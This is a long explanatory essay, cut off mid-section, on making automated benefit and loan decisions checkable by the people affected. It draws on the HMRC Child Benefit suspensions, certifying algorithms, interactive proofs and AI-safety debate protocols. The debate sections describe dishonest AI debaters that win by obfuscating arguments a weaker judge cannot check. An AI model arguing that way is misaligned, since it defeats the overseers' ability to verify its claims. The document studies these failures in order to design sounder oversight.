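# Designing AI decisions so that affected people can cheaply verify or refute them

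## What it takes for an affected person to check a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about individual people, such as whether a bank lends to them or a welfare agency pays them. Some systems apply a fixed rule to a person's record. Others use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to past cases and then use it to score new ones. Any such system will sometimes be wrong, and the affected person, the one the decision is about, usually has the most to gain from discovering the error. That person is rarely a programmer or a lawyer and may have only one evening to check the decision. How much they can check depends largely on the evidence the organisation supplies with it. Computer scientists call the person or program that checks a decision or an answer the verifier.

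In an invented case, a housing agency stops a claimant's benefit because its system records a monthly income of 2,150, which is above the limit of 2,000. The record lists wages of 1,350 and counts a single payment of 400 twice, so the true income is 1,750 and the claimant qualifies. A machine-learning model in the same system also gives the claimant a fraud score of 0.73, and the agency flags the claim because it investigates anyone who scores above 0.70.

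### Five kinds of error

The duplicated payment is a wrong input, meaning the record contains something false about the claimant. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe how such errors get into a lender's files. An applicant changes jobs, a credit history contains redundant entries, or the lender picks up the court records of a stranger with the same name. Applicants seldom notice, because they typically know only what they entered themselves and can overlook mistakes even in those entries.

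A missing fact is a true and relevant fact that the system never received. Suppose a nephew moved in with the claimant two months ago, and the limit for the larger household is 2,300. The decision could then be wrong even if every line of the record is accurate.

An example of a wrong rule is last year's limit of 2,000 applied when this year's is 2,200. In a wrong calculation, the entries and the limit are right but the arithmetic is wrong, as when software converts weekly pay to monthly pay by multiplying by five. A double count can also be a calculation error. If the record listed the 400 once and the software added it twice, correcting the record would change nothing. These errors look alike from outside. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whom a bank turns down for a high debt-to-income ratio.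 The cause might be a clerical error, a faulty formula or outdated data, but the refusal would read the same in each case.

The fraud score can fail in a different way, by making a wrong prediction, as even a good model sometimes does. Suppose that 73 of every hundred people who score 0.73 have committed fraud. The score is then correct as a probability, but 27 of those hundred people are innocent.

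| Error | What the claimant can see | What only the agency can see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The false entry, once the agency shows the entries | Where the entry came from and how many other files have the same fault |
| Missing fact | The fact itself | Whether the system has any field for it |
| Wrong rule | The mismatch, if the notice states the limit and the law is public | The rule as programmers wrote it into the software |
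| Wrong calculation | The wrong total, if the notice gives the entries and the formula | The faulty step in the code |
| Wrong prediction | Whether they committed fraud | The model, its inputs and its error rate at that score |

With the entries, the limit and the formula on one sheet of paper, a claimant could find most errors of the first four kinds without technical help. The agency would have trouble finding some of them because its record may not show, for example, that the 400 arrived only once. Claimants also know for certain whether the fraud score is right about them, but they have almost no way to show it.

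Missing facts caused much of the trouble when HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants in 2025. The Home Office had matched their names to airline passenger data that seemed to place them abroad. The National Audit Office (2026), the public spending watchdog, reported in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* that the data recorded intended journeys, so a family that cancelled a trip could appear to have left. The data also covered only flights, so it missed people who returned by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel or across the land border into Northern Ireland. HMRC told the watchdog that its staff, not an automated process, decided to suspend payments. By 27 July 2026, according to a letter from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and confirmed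 about 14,400 of those claimants as eligible. In Northern Ireland, it had confirmed 744 out of 826 as eligible.

The claimants knew about their cancelled trips and ferry crossings, but HMRC also had useful evidence in its own payroll records. When staff went back to those records to see who was still working in the UK, they reinstated 5,327 payments without needing anything from the claimants.

### Explanation, raw evidence and audit trail

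An explanation gives the reasons for a system's decision, such as a list of the factors that counted most. In the housing case it might read: "Your monthly income is above the limit. Your fraud score is high mainly because of irregular earnings and a recent change of address." People with a legal right to reasons typically receive this kind of explanation. It could describe the software accurately and still be no help, because it passes on the false income figure without the entries behind it.

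Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that a person who learns that their risk score was 0.73 has an explanation of sorts, but cannot verify the calculation, compare the result with similar cases or test what a different input would have done. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) also point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that an explanation written by a language model can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer.

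Raw-evidence disclosure means showing the data, documents or quotations on which a decision rests, without the system's reasoning or verdict. For the claimant, this is a dated list of payments: 1,350 in wages, 400 on the 14th, 400 on the 14th. A claimant who remembers being paid only once that day would notice the duplicate. For the fraud score, the agency would list the model's inputs, such as monthly earnings and address history. The claimant could correct a wrong address but could not tell from the list how much it had affected the score.

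Huang and Grote compare this kind of disclosure with counterfactuals, a popular form of explanation that describes a change that would have altered the outcome. A claimant who knows that their income is 1,750 would notice an error if told, "Had your recorded income been under 2,000, your benefit would have continued." But many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and the agency could instead send one about household size, which would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote conclude that it is easier and better to ask people directly whether the record about them is correct, and that doing so guarantees that any error will come to light. Asking directly does not guarantee this, since people misremember and skim, but it is still easier and better than sending a counterfactual.

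An audit trail is a record of the inputs, model version and steps that led to a decision. It is tamper-evident if later changes can be detected. The claimant's audit trail would have an entry for each event: the arrival of the 400 from one data feed, its arrival again from another, the total of 2,150, the comparison with the limit, the score with the model's version number, and the order to stop payment. Few claimants would want to read it, but it helps whoever investigates afterwards to locate the fault and establish what the agency knew at the time. The version number matters because the agency may since have replaced its model, and if the new one scores the claimant at 0.66, that does not show whether the old one computed 0.73 correctly. Stewart therefore proposes that organisations keep logs for three years and run any later tests on the version that made the decision.

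Such a test is a what-if query, in which the person asks the system what it would have decided on different inputs. If the fraud model uses recorded income, the claimant could ask what the score would be at 1,750. People seem to want something like this. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people questioned a researcher about one of two systems, an employment predictor for job-seekers or a health wristband for the elderly. Some asked how the algorithm would handle their own case, and one asked what the options for correction were. These were only a handful of several hundred questions, and the participants were voting on whether to adopt a system, so the study is only a weak guide to what someone whose benefit had been stopped would ask.

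### Refuting a decision and getting it reversed

Verifying a decision (establishing that it is right) and refuting it (establishing that it is wrong) can take very different amounts of work. The claimant refutes the income finding with one page of a bank statement, but verifying a correct finding would mean going through every entry, the limit, the sum and the make-up of the household. Zhang and colleagues use the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule for clashes. If the schedule has to meet 40 requirements and breaks one, checking one requirement at random has a 1 in 40 chance of finding the clash. Twenty such checks, each drawn afresh from all 40, find it about 40% of the time. Finding one clash refutes the claim that the schedule works, but twenty checks that find none leave considerable doubt. Organisations can sometimes make verification easier by attaching a certificate,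 which is extra information that lets people check an answer quickly.

Refuting a decision is not always easier than verifying it. No bank statement can prove that someone has not committed fraud. Refuting one ground for a decision may also leave another in place, so the claimant who successfully disputes the income finding still has a fraud score of 0.73 on file.

Contestability is the ability of an affected person to show that a past decision was wrong and have it reversed. Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision next time, assuming the present decision is correct. Confusing the two can make people lose money. If a claimant's monthly income is wrongly recorded as 2,150, which is 150 over the limit, good recourse advice based on that record is to earn at least 150 less each month. A claimant who followed it would lose wages unnecessarily, because their real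 income was never over the limit. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the two by what the person believes. Someone seeking recourse trusts the decision, while someone contesting it believes that it does not match the facts.

Huang and Grote call a person's relationship with the organisation cooperative in recourse and adversarial in contestation, since the organisation may have reasons to hide its mistakes. They also distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and their definition of contestability requires only the first. Reversal is a stricter test, and the one that matters to a person who is short of rent. A duplicated line in the payment list should be enough to trigger a review, but overturning the decision might also take the bank statement and a rerun on the corrected figure.

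### When a check is worth making

Whether anyone bothers to check depends on the odds and the effort. A simple condition, offered purely as an illustration, is that checking pays when

(chance the decision is wrong) × (chance that checking gets it reversed) × (gain from reversal) > cost of checking.

The middle term is the chance of reversal given that the decision is wrong. For example, a claimant might think there is a 1 in 10 chance of an error and expect a wrong decision to be reversed half the time. If reversal would gain them £1,000, about as much as 37 weeks of Child Benefit for a first child at the 2026–27 rate, the left side is 0.1 × 0.5 × £1,000 = £50. The check is then worth making if the claimant values the time, postage and worry it takes at £20, but not at £80.

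Evidence changes this calculation even when the appeal stays expensive. Suppose the agency encloses the payment list, and reading it costs the claimant 2 and reveals any error. The claimant then spends 80 on an appeal only in the one case in ten where there is an error. The expected gain is 0.1 × (0.5 × 1,000 − 80) − 2 = 40, compared with an average loss of 30 from appealing without the list.

HMRC's case shows how much the effort required of claimants can change. Those whose travel was to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, got a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. After calls from claimants rose sharply in October 2025, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without further documents. But the National Audit Office thought this had probably lowered the standard of evidence, which would also have made it easier for ineligible claimants to pass.

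Outsiders can't easily guess the chance of error, and organisations can misjudge it too. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses an algorithm to select housing benefit claims for review. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2024), says that two out of three "high risk" cases in the pilot were receiving the wrong amount. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that over three years of live use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate. A flagged claim has not yet been refused, but if a claimant knew that six in ten stopped payments were mistakes, the left side of the condition would rise from 50 to 300, and even the appeal costing 80 would be worth making without knowing whether the decision was wrong.

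The condition doesn't account for whether a person has the money to check. Someone with no savings may be unable to spend 20 now for an expected 50 later. It also leaves out the benefit to other people. When one person points out a duplicated payment, the agency may find a faulty data feed that affected thousands of other files.

### The same problem in AI research

Researchers in scalable oversight face a problem with the same structure, because they study how people or weaker models can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions of the task. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making good use of limited human oversight in training a model to behave as intended, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the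 relevant skills. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) borrows its setting from the theory of proof systems, where a powerful but untrusted prover must convince a weak verifier that the result of a hard computation is correct. Many of the same questions arise when the prover is the agency's system and the verifier is the claimant. Most of the evidence from this field comes from theory and experiments, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

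A weak verifier in this research typically lacks skill or computing power. A claimant lacks both, but has the advantage of often knowing facts about the case that the system does not have. The claimant is at a disadvantage with the rewinding method, which assumes that the verifier controls the AI model and can run it again from an earlier point. A claimant can do this only if the agency permits what-if queries.

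An affected person may also know a fact without knowing that it matters. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows every detail of their own life but cannot tell the doctor which one is relevant. The housing claimant knows that a nephew moved in, but may never think to mention it unless they read in the notice that the limit depends on household size.

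## Theory: when checking an answer costs less than finding it

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of a maze. An AI system tells a person that the maze can be solved and draws a path from the entrance to the exit. Finding a path can mean trying every corridor, but checking one only requires following the line and making sure it never crosses a wall. The drawn path is a certificate that the person can check without trusting the system or knowing how it searched.

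If the line crosses a wall, the person learns only that this path fails. Another path may exist, so the answer "yes, there is a way out" could still be right. Proving that there is no way out takes a different certificate, which exists at least for a maze on paper with both openings in the outer wall. The openings split the outer wall into two pieces, and if an unbroken inner wall joins those pieces, nobody can get through. A system that answers "no" could highlight that inner wall.

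The certificate also has to prove the system's actual claim. Suppose the maze has three exits and the system names the one nearest the entrance. A path to that exit proves that people can reach it, but another exit might be nearer. Fok and Weld expect that people would judge well if the system drew the shortest path to all three, but people would still have to trust that each path was the shortest. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives a certificate that removes the need for that trust. The system labels every junction and exit with its distance from the entrance, which is labelled 0. No label may be larger than a neighbour's label plus the length of the corridor between them, and every label except the entrance's must exactly equal that sum for at least one neighbour. Labels that meet these conditions are the true shortest distances. If a corridor of length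 4 joins a junction labelled 3 to an exit labelled 8, at least one label is wrong, because the exit's label can be no larger than 3 + 4 = 7.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. A standard example is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that an AI system can prove all the conditions can hold at once just by supplying values that satisfy them. A human can then substitute the values and check each condition. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds such values, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question. A "no" is harder to certify because theorists know of no type of short certificate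 that works for every list of conditions that cannot all hold, and most doubt that there is one.

### Programs that return a certificate

A certifying algorithm, as McConnell and colleagues describe it, returns each output with a witness, or certificate, and a separate checker accepts the output only if the witness proves it correct for the user's input. One of their examples amounts to asking whether a host can split guests between two rooms so that no two who quarrel share a room. For "yes", the witness is a list of who goes in which room. For "no", it is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom quarrels with the next. If the host sends five such guests alternately to the two rooms, the fifth ends up with the first, and those two quarrel. The user can check this without knowing why such a ring exists whenever the answer is "no".

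A bug led two programmers, Mehlhorn and Näher, to adopt this approach. In 1991 their software library, LEDA, gained a test of whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a drawing, with no crossings, of a network that the program had classified as non-planar. The drawing refuted the answer at once, but Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the bug. They later changed the program so that a "non-planar" answer also came with proof, a small part of the network that cannot be drawn without a crossing. A claimant with a bank statement can likewise show that a decision is wrong without knowing which line of code is at fault.

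Checkers can be much shorter than the programs they check. McConnell and colleagues count 900 lines of code in LEDA's planarity module and 130 in its checkers. They count 280 lines in another module, which pairs as many members of a group as possible given who could pair with whom, and 26 in its checker. Even a short checker can be wrong. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) report in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* that a published version of the pairing checker never tested whether anyone appeared in two pairs. They then verified a checker for this problem with proof software.

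McConnell and colleagues also explain why a full record of a program's run makes a poor certificate. A user can confirm that the record matches the program, but would also need a proof that the program is correct to conclude that the output is correct. An agency's audit trail has the same weakness. It can show that the software multiplied weekly pay by five to get monthly pay, but the claimant still has to find out that five is the wrong multiplier.

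### Completeness, soundness and interactive proofs

A method of checking is complete if the verifier accepts correct answers that come with proper evidence, and sound if the verifier rejects wrong answers, however persuasive the evidence. If an explanation is so fluent that people accept it whether or not the decision is right, the check is complete but not sound. Affected people especially need soundness, because the evidence comes from the same organisation that may have made the mistake.

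In an interactive proof, the verifier asks questions as well as reading evidence, and chooses them at random so that the prover can't prepare answers. For example, a colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that two pens are red and green, even though the pens look identical to them. They hide the pens, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask the friend whether they have changed places. If the colours differ, the friend always answers correctly, so the test is complete. If the colours are the same, the friend can only guess, and the test is sound except for the 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row.

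In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues allow for a human who does, and they show that each extra check then makes a true claim more likely to be rejected, even as it makes a false claim less likely to be accepted. Suppose the organiser in their example, who has a conference schedule with 40 requirements, sees a clash that isn't there once in every 50 checks. If the organiser checks every requirement and rejects the schedule at the first apparent clash, a good schedule will be rejected 55% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). The organiser would do better with an opponent who wanted the schedule to fail and could point straight to a clash, because there would then be only one requirement to check.

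### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding such an opponent to AI supervision. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues think experiments have to settle whether this holds for each kind of question.

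Counting prime numbers illustrates how a judge can settle a question that is too large to check directly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and she says 4 for 1–8 and 3 for 9–16. These counts must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of them is too. Bob disputes the count for 9–16. Alice splits her 3 into 1 for 9–12 and 2 for 13–16, and Bob disputes the count for 13–16. She splits the 2 into 1 for 13–14 and 1 for 15–16, and Bob disputes the count for 15–16. Alice now has to say which of those two numbers is prime. She says 15, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5. The judge has checked three small sums and one number. For a range of about a million numbers, 20 halvings would be enough.

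Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate by the classes of problems it lets a judge settle. A judge limited to polynomial time can settle problems in P without help, and problems in NP if somebody supplies a certificate. With two debaters who play perfectly and a polynomial number of turns, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this only an analogy, because they don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

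### Cross-examination

Even a debate that a judge could follow may be too long to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count the bits that the judge has to read. They call the smallest number of bits needed to settle a question its debate query complexity.

They treat the computation behind an answer as a circuit made of gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If Alice claims that the circuit's final output is 0 and Bob claims that it is 1, cross-examination goes as follows:

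1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts what she has written or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. He can also point out that her own final output is 1.
3. The verifier reads the number of the gate that Bob named, the output that Alice wrote for it and its two inputs, and applies the gate's rule. If Bob is right, Alice loses. Otherwise she wins.

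Suppose a claimant qualifies for a benefit if they live in the area, have a low enough income and have low enough savings. All three are true, so the inputs are 1, 1 and 1. Gate 1 combines residence and income, gate 2 combines its output with savings, and both are AND gates. Alice claims that the claimant doesn't qualify, so she needs a 0 at gate 2. If she writes a correct 1 for gate 1 and then a 0 for gate 2, Bob names gate 2. If she writes 0 for gate 1, the 0 at gate 2 follows from it, so Bob names gate 1 instead. Alice can't avoid a false step, because if every output followed from its inputs, the final one would be correct.

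The verifier needs log₂(number of gates) bits to read which gate Bob named, and 3 more for its output and two inputs. This gives the bound:

bits read ≤ log₂(circuit size) + 3

The verifier reads 13 bits for a circuit of 1,024 gates (2¹⁰) and 23 bits for one of 1,048,576 gates (2²⁰), so a circuit about a thousand times larger adds only ten bits. The work for Alice and Bob grows much more, because Alice has to write out about a million outputs instead of a thousand, and Bob has to find the bad one among them.

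Cross-examination can also reduce the judge's work in a longer debate. Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob challenges one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the judge can settle a question by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, if and only if the question is in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a modest amount of prepared advice that depends only on the input's length. So if a debate can settle a question before an efficient judge, a debate can also settle it before a judge who reads very little.

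According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a judge needs to read around 20 bits when the input is a million bits long. That is the minimum for a question in which every bit of the input can matter, and some questions will need more. If the judge's procedure took a trillion gates, for instance, the bound would be 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

### The judge, the rules and the opponent

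These results need a judge who would be right about every step that might come up, because the debaters influence which one the judge sees. If a judge would misread one gate in 10,000, a circuit of a million gates has about a hundred places where a dishonest debater might win. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Saunders and others (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The method could flag some invalid arguments, but judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

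Everyone also has to agree on what makes a step correct. Nobody can dispute the rule for an AND gate. But suppose the agency's calculation includes the line "310 a week × 5 = 1,550 a month". A verifier who checked only the multiplication would pass it. Under the agency's rule, however, monthly pay is weekly pay times 52 divided by 12, which gives 1,343. A verifier can catch the error only if the notice states the rule or the verifier already knows it. Some steps, such as deciding whether two people live together as a couple, may have no rule precise enough to settle them.

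The opponent may be the hardest part to supply. If Bob overlooks the bad gate, the verifier never checks it and Alice wins, much as an agency's decision stands if nobody contests it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited ability and list the effect of more realistic limits as an open problem.

It is unclear who would play Bob for a housing claimant. The claimant has the motive and knows which payments arrived, so they could catch the duplicated 400, but they may not know that the agency used last year's limit. A welfare adviser is more likely to know the limit, but needs the file and time to read it. A reviewer inside the agency has the file and knows the rules, but may gain nothing by proving their employer wrong, whereas Bob in a debate gains whenever Alice loses. An AI model working for the claimant could search a long file cheaply and ask the claimant about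 anything it couldn't check itself. All of them would need the agency to disclose its steps before they could point to an error in one.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A capable opponent with the whole file may still fail to find an error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited ability and proved that, in its protocols, the side arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger payoff even with limited computing time. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that debaters in this approach have to write out their full argument in steps that a human can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that the written-out argument can easily be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short.

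Debaters can avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into sub-claims and pursuing only one, but this creates the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into sub-claims so hard that the honest debater can't find the false one, even if both know there is one.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number X, and splits the claim in two, saying that the number has no factor from 2 up to X and none between X and its square root. Exactly one of these sub-claims is false. If an honest debater could always tell which one, they could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, but nobody has a practical way to factor numbers like this. So the honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake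 somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation also emerged naturally in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

The proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then has to choose a sub-claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example of the large number, Bob could give each sub-claim 50%. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably show that Bob is wrong, and Bob wins.

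For completeness, Alice needs sub-claims that she can solve and a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't change the conclusion much. Soundness doesn't depend on stability. An honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, with computing effort comparable to hers. The current version of the proof, from July 2026, corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

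The drawback is that the judge will reject some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 20 steps are all true, and Bob gives each one a 95% chance of being true. If no two steps are ever false together, the 5% chances of error add up to 100%, so some step is always false. Bob can therefore rate every step as very likely true and still leave the conclusion with no support.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. After Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors in single sub-claims, in which case she loses, or choose a sub-claim to debate further. The paper's example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most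 half do, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from her two-thirds and has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking a bad one. Ten such picks would find one 94% of the time. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one bad paper is enough to defeat her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, but the protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive.

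This method saves more work when sub-claims have sub-claims of their own. With three levels and a 1 in 4 chance at each, Bob reaches a false statement at least once in 64 attempts on average. With 99 sub-claims for every claim, the full tree would have 970,299 end points. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to asking human judges questions and using their answers can do substantially better.

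Li and colleagues' guarantee is also more useful to an individual, because their protocol gives an honest Bob a very high chance of winning on every question where Alice is wrong. Prover-estimator debate is sound on average over many questions, so it could be reliable overall and still fail in one person's case.

### Income and fraud in the benefit case

The housing agency's income decision is highly sensitive, because it fails if any one of the three recorded payments is false. That hardly matters when the claimant can check all three. The decision can have a short certificate containing a dated list of payments with the payer and account for each, their sum, the household size the agency used, and the limit for that size with its legal source. To prove that an income is over 2,000, the agency only has to list enough payments to exceed that amount. This claimant received only 1,350 and 400,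 a total of 1,750, so the agency's list must contain a false payment.

The claimant will notice the false payment only by comparing the list with something other than the agency's record. Cross-examination doesn't test the inputs, so every step could be right and the total still wrong because the file contains the 400 twice. McConnell and colleagues describe a similar risk with programs that can alter their own input. To check a sorted list, for example, the checker must confirm that the items are in order and compare them with an untouched copy of the input to see that they are the same items. The claimant's nearest equivalent to that copy is a bank statement.

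The fraud score of 0.73 involves two claims. The first is that the model produces 0.73 from the claimant's data. Cross-examination could in principle settle this because it is a computation, and the verifier would read only 33 bits even for a circuit of about a billion (2³⁰) gates. The second is that the claimant committed fraud, which nothing in the file can certify. If two claimants have identical files but only one is guilty, any method that looks only at the files must reach the same verdict on both and will be wrong about one of them.

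*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* describes research on scalable oversight as starting from a function that is hard for humans to compute but easy for an AI system. Someone's payments determine their income total, but their earnings pattern and address history don't determine whether they committed fraud. Fok and Weld make the same point with two identical loan applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Irving and colleagues recognised this limit in 2018, writing that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. In a fraud case, somebody may be able to supply the missing evidence, such as an employer's record that accounts for the irregular earnings, but it has to come from outside the file.

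## Theory: what evidence can overturn a prediction about a person

When a lender refuses a loan because it expects the applicant to default, nobody can check the prediction, since the loan that would have tested it never happens. Nor can the housing agency's file settle whether the claimant committed fraud. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should still make an organisation reverse such a decision by its own standards. They distinguish three decisions about the same person, which for a loan are:

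- The normatively correct decision is the one the lender would make if it knew what it wants to know. It approves the loan if the applicant would repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is the right one given a particular set of facts about the applicant. The lender approves if, among people with exactly those facts, the share who repay is above a threshold it has chosen.
- The actual decision comes from a model's estimate of that share, based on the facts in the lender's records. The estimate and the records can both be wrong.

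In symbols, y is 1 if the applicant would repay, x is the true facts about the applicant, p(x) is the true share of people with those facts who repay, and τ is the threshold. A hat marks the model's estimate, and a tilde marks the facts on record.

normatively correct: approve if y = 1

epistemically correct: approve if p(x) > τ

actual: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 70%, and 80% of people with one applicant's true income and debts repay. If the model's estimate for this applicant is 65%, the lender refuses the loan, and the refusal is epistemically wrong. If the estimate is 80%, the lender approves it. If the applicant then loses their job and defaults, the approval was epistemically correct but normatively wrong. A lender that sets a threshold accepts that some of its decisions will turn out this way.

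"Normative" refers only to the lender's own aims, which may themselves be unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues use this standard because people and organisations settle most disputes without a court, and an organisation can't easily dismiss evidence that it has broken its own rules. They then rank what an applicant might be able to show:

| What the applicant can show | Level | Enough to overturn the refusal? |
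|---|---|---|
| They would have repaid | Normative contestability | Yes |
| Their true facts put them above the threshold | Epistemic contestability | Yes |
| The model makes a wrong decision for them or someone similar | Somewhere contestability | No |
| The model's estimate is off for them or someone similar | Somewhere inaccuracy | No |

### Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors

Much of the hope that explanations could help people contest decisions goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). The paper proposed telling a loan applicant, for example, that the lender refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. Such statements were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. An organisation can produce them by running its model on altered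 inputs, without explaining how the model works, which lowers the risk of revealing trade secrets.

Wachter and colleagues also argued that knowing the reason for a decision makes it easier to contest. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about a person, and they read EU data protection law as not requiring it to identify the ones that mattered most. Someone who learns that a refusal was based on low income can go straight to the income data and look for errors or gaps.

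Freiesleben and colleagues examine counterfactuals and two other methods, using models they trained on a public data set of 1,000 German loan applicants. They pair each method with a rule of thumb that people might use to judge the result.

A counterfactual here is the smallest change to a file that would reverse the decision. The model rejected one applicant's request for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. This conflicts with the continuity rule that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision.

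LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the file. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving each fact a positive or negative weight. For the same applicant, the amount requested had a weight of +0.0614, so asking for more money appeared to help. This conflicts with the monotonicity rule that a larger request should never improve someone's chances.

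An anchor is a short rule that determines the model's decision in nearly all similar cases, whatever the other facts are. For another applicant, the anchor was having certain types of current account and a loan longer than 31.5 months. The model refused all 83 people in its training data who met both conditions. Ten of them also fitted a rule, based on savings and loan length, that Freiesleben and colleagues took as a plausible reason for approval.

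These rules of thumb have exceptions. A lender can treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. An applicant with a very high income may be less likely to repay if the income comes from volatile self-employment.

### An error nearby

Even when the rule of thumb is right, a clash doesn't show that the decision about the person is wrong. If the two requests for 1,344 and 1,382 deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about exactly one of them. Its mistake may have been to approve somebody else's larger request, rather than to refuse the applicant's.

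A slightly adapted counterexample from the paper shows this. Each applicant has a score x between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repaying, and the lender wants to approve people whose chance is at least 0.5. But its model estimates the chance as 2x for scores below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for the rest. An applicant with a score of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. With a score of 0.26, the estimate would have been 0.52 and the lender would have approved. The scores are so close that both applicants should get the same decision, so the two decisions do conflict. But both applicants' true chances are below 0.5, so the refusal is correct and the approval at 0.26 is the error.

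LIME can mislead in the same way. For an applicant with a score of 0.6, its formula would be 2 − 2x, which wrongly suggests that a higher score hurts. The model's estimate for this applicant is off, at 0.8 instead of 0.6, but the model correctly approves this applicant and everyone with a similar score. LIME's formula is also usually only an approximation of the model, so a clash may come from the formula and not from the model. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof rules this out by requiring the formula to fit the model closely.

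If the rule for approval is a sufficient reason to approve, the model is wrong to refuse anyone who meets it. An applicant who meets the rule could show this with the rule alone, without seeing the anchor. If an applicant meets only the anchor, the conflict between the anchor and the rule concerns other people, who meet both.

Sometimes a plain error rate would be more useful than any of these explanations. The model that refused the request for 1,344 classified about 68% of its test applicants correctly, while a lender that approved everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. Freiesleben and colleagues had deliberately let the model overfit to quirks in its training data. Their figures imply that it refused about 70 of 200 test applicants, and that 37 of those 70 were good risks. Knowing that more than half of the refusals were mistakes would give a refused applicant a better reason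 to appeal than knowing about the extra 38.

### What explanations can still do

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people usually use intuition to get from an explanation to a judgement. This can work well, as in a study they describe where a model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Anyone who knows a little about asthma would suspect an error. The patients with asthma had done better because they watched their breathing, reached hospital sooner and got more intensive care. With that explanation, experts could see that the model had a fault affecting every patient with asthma.

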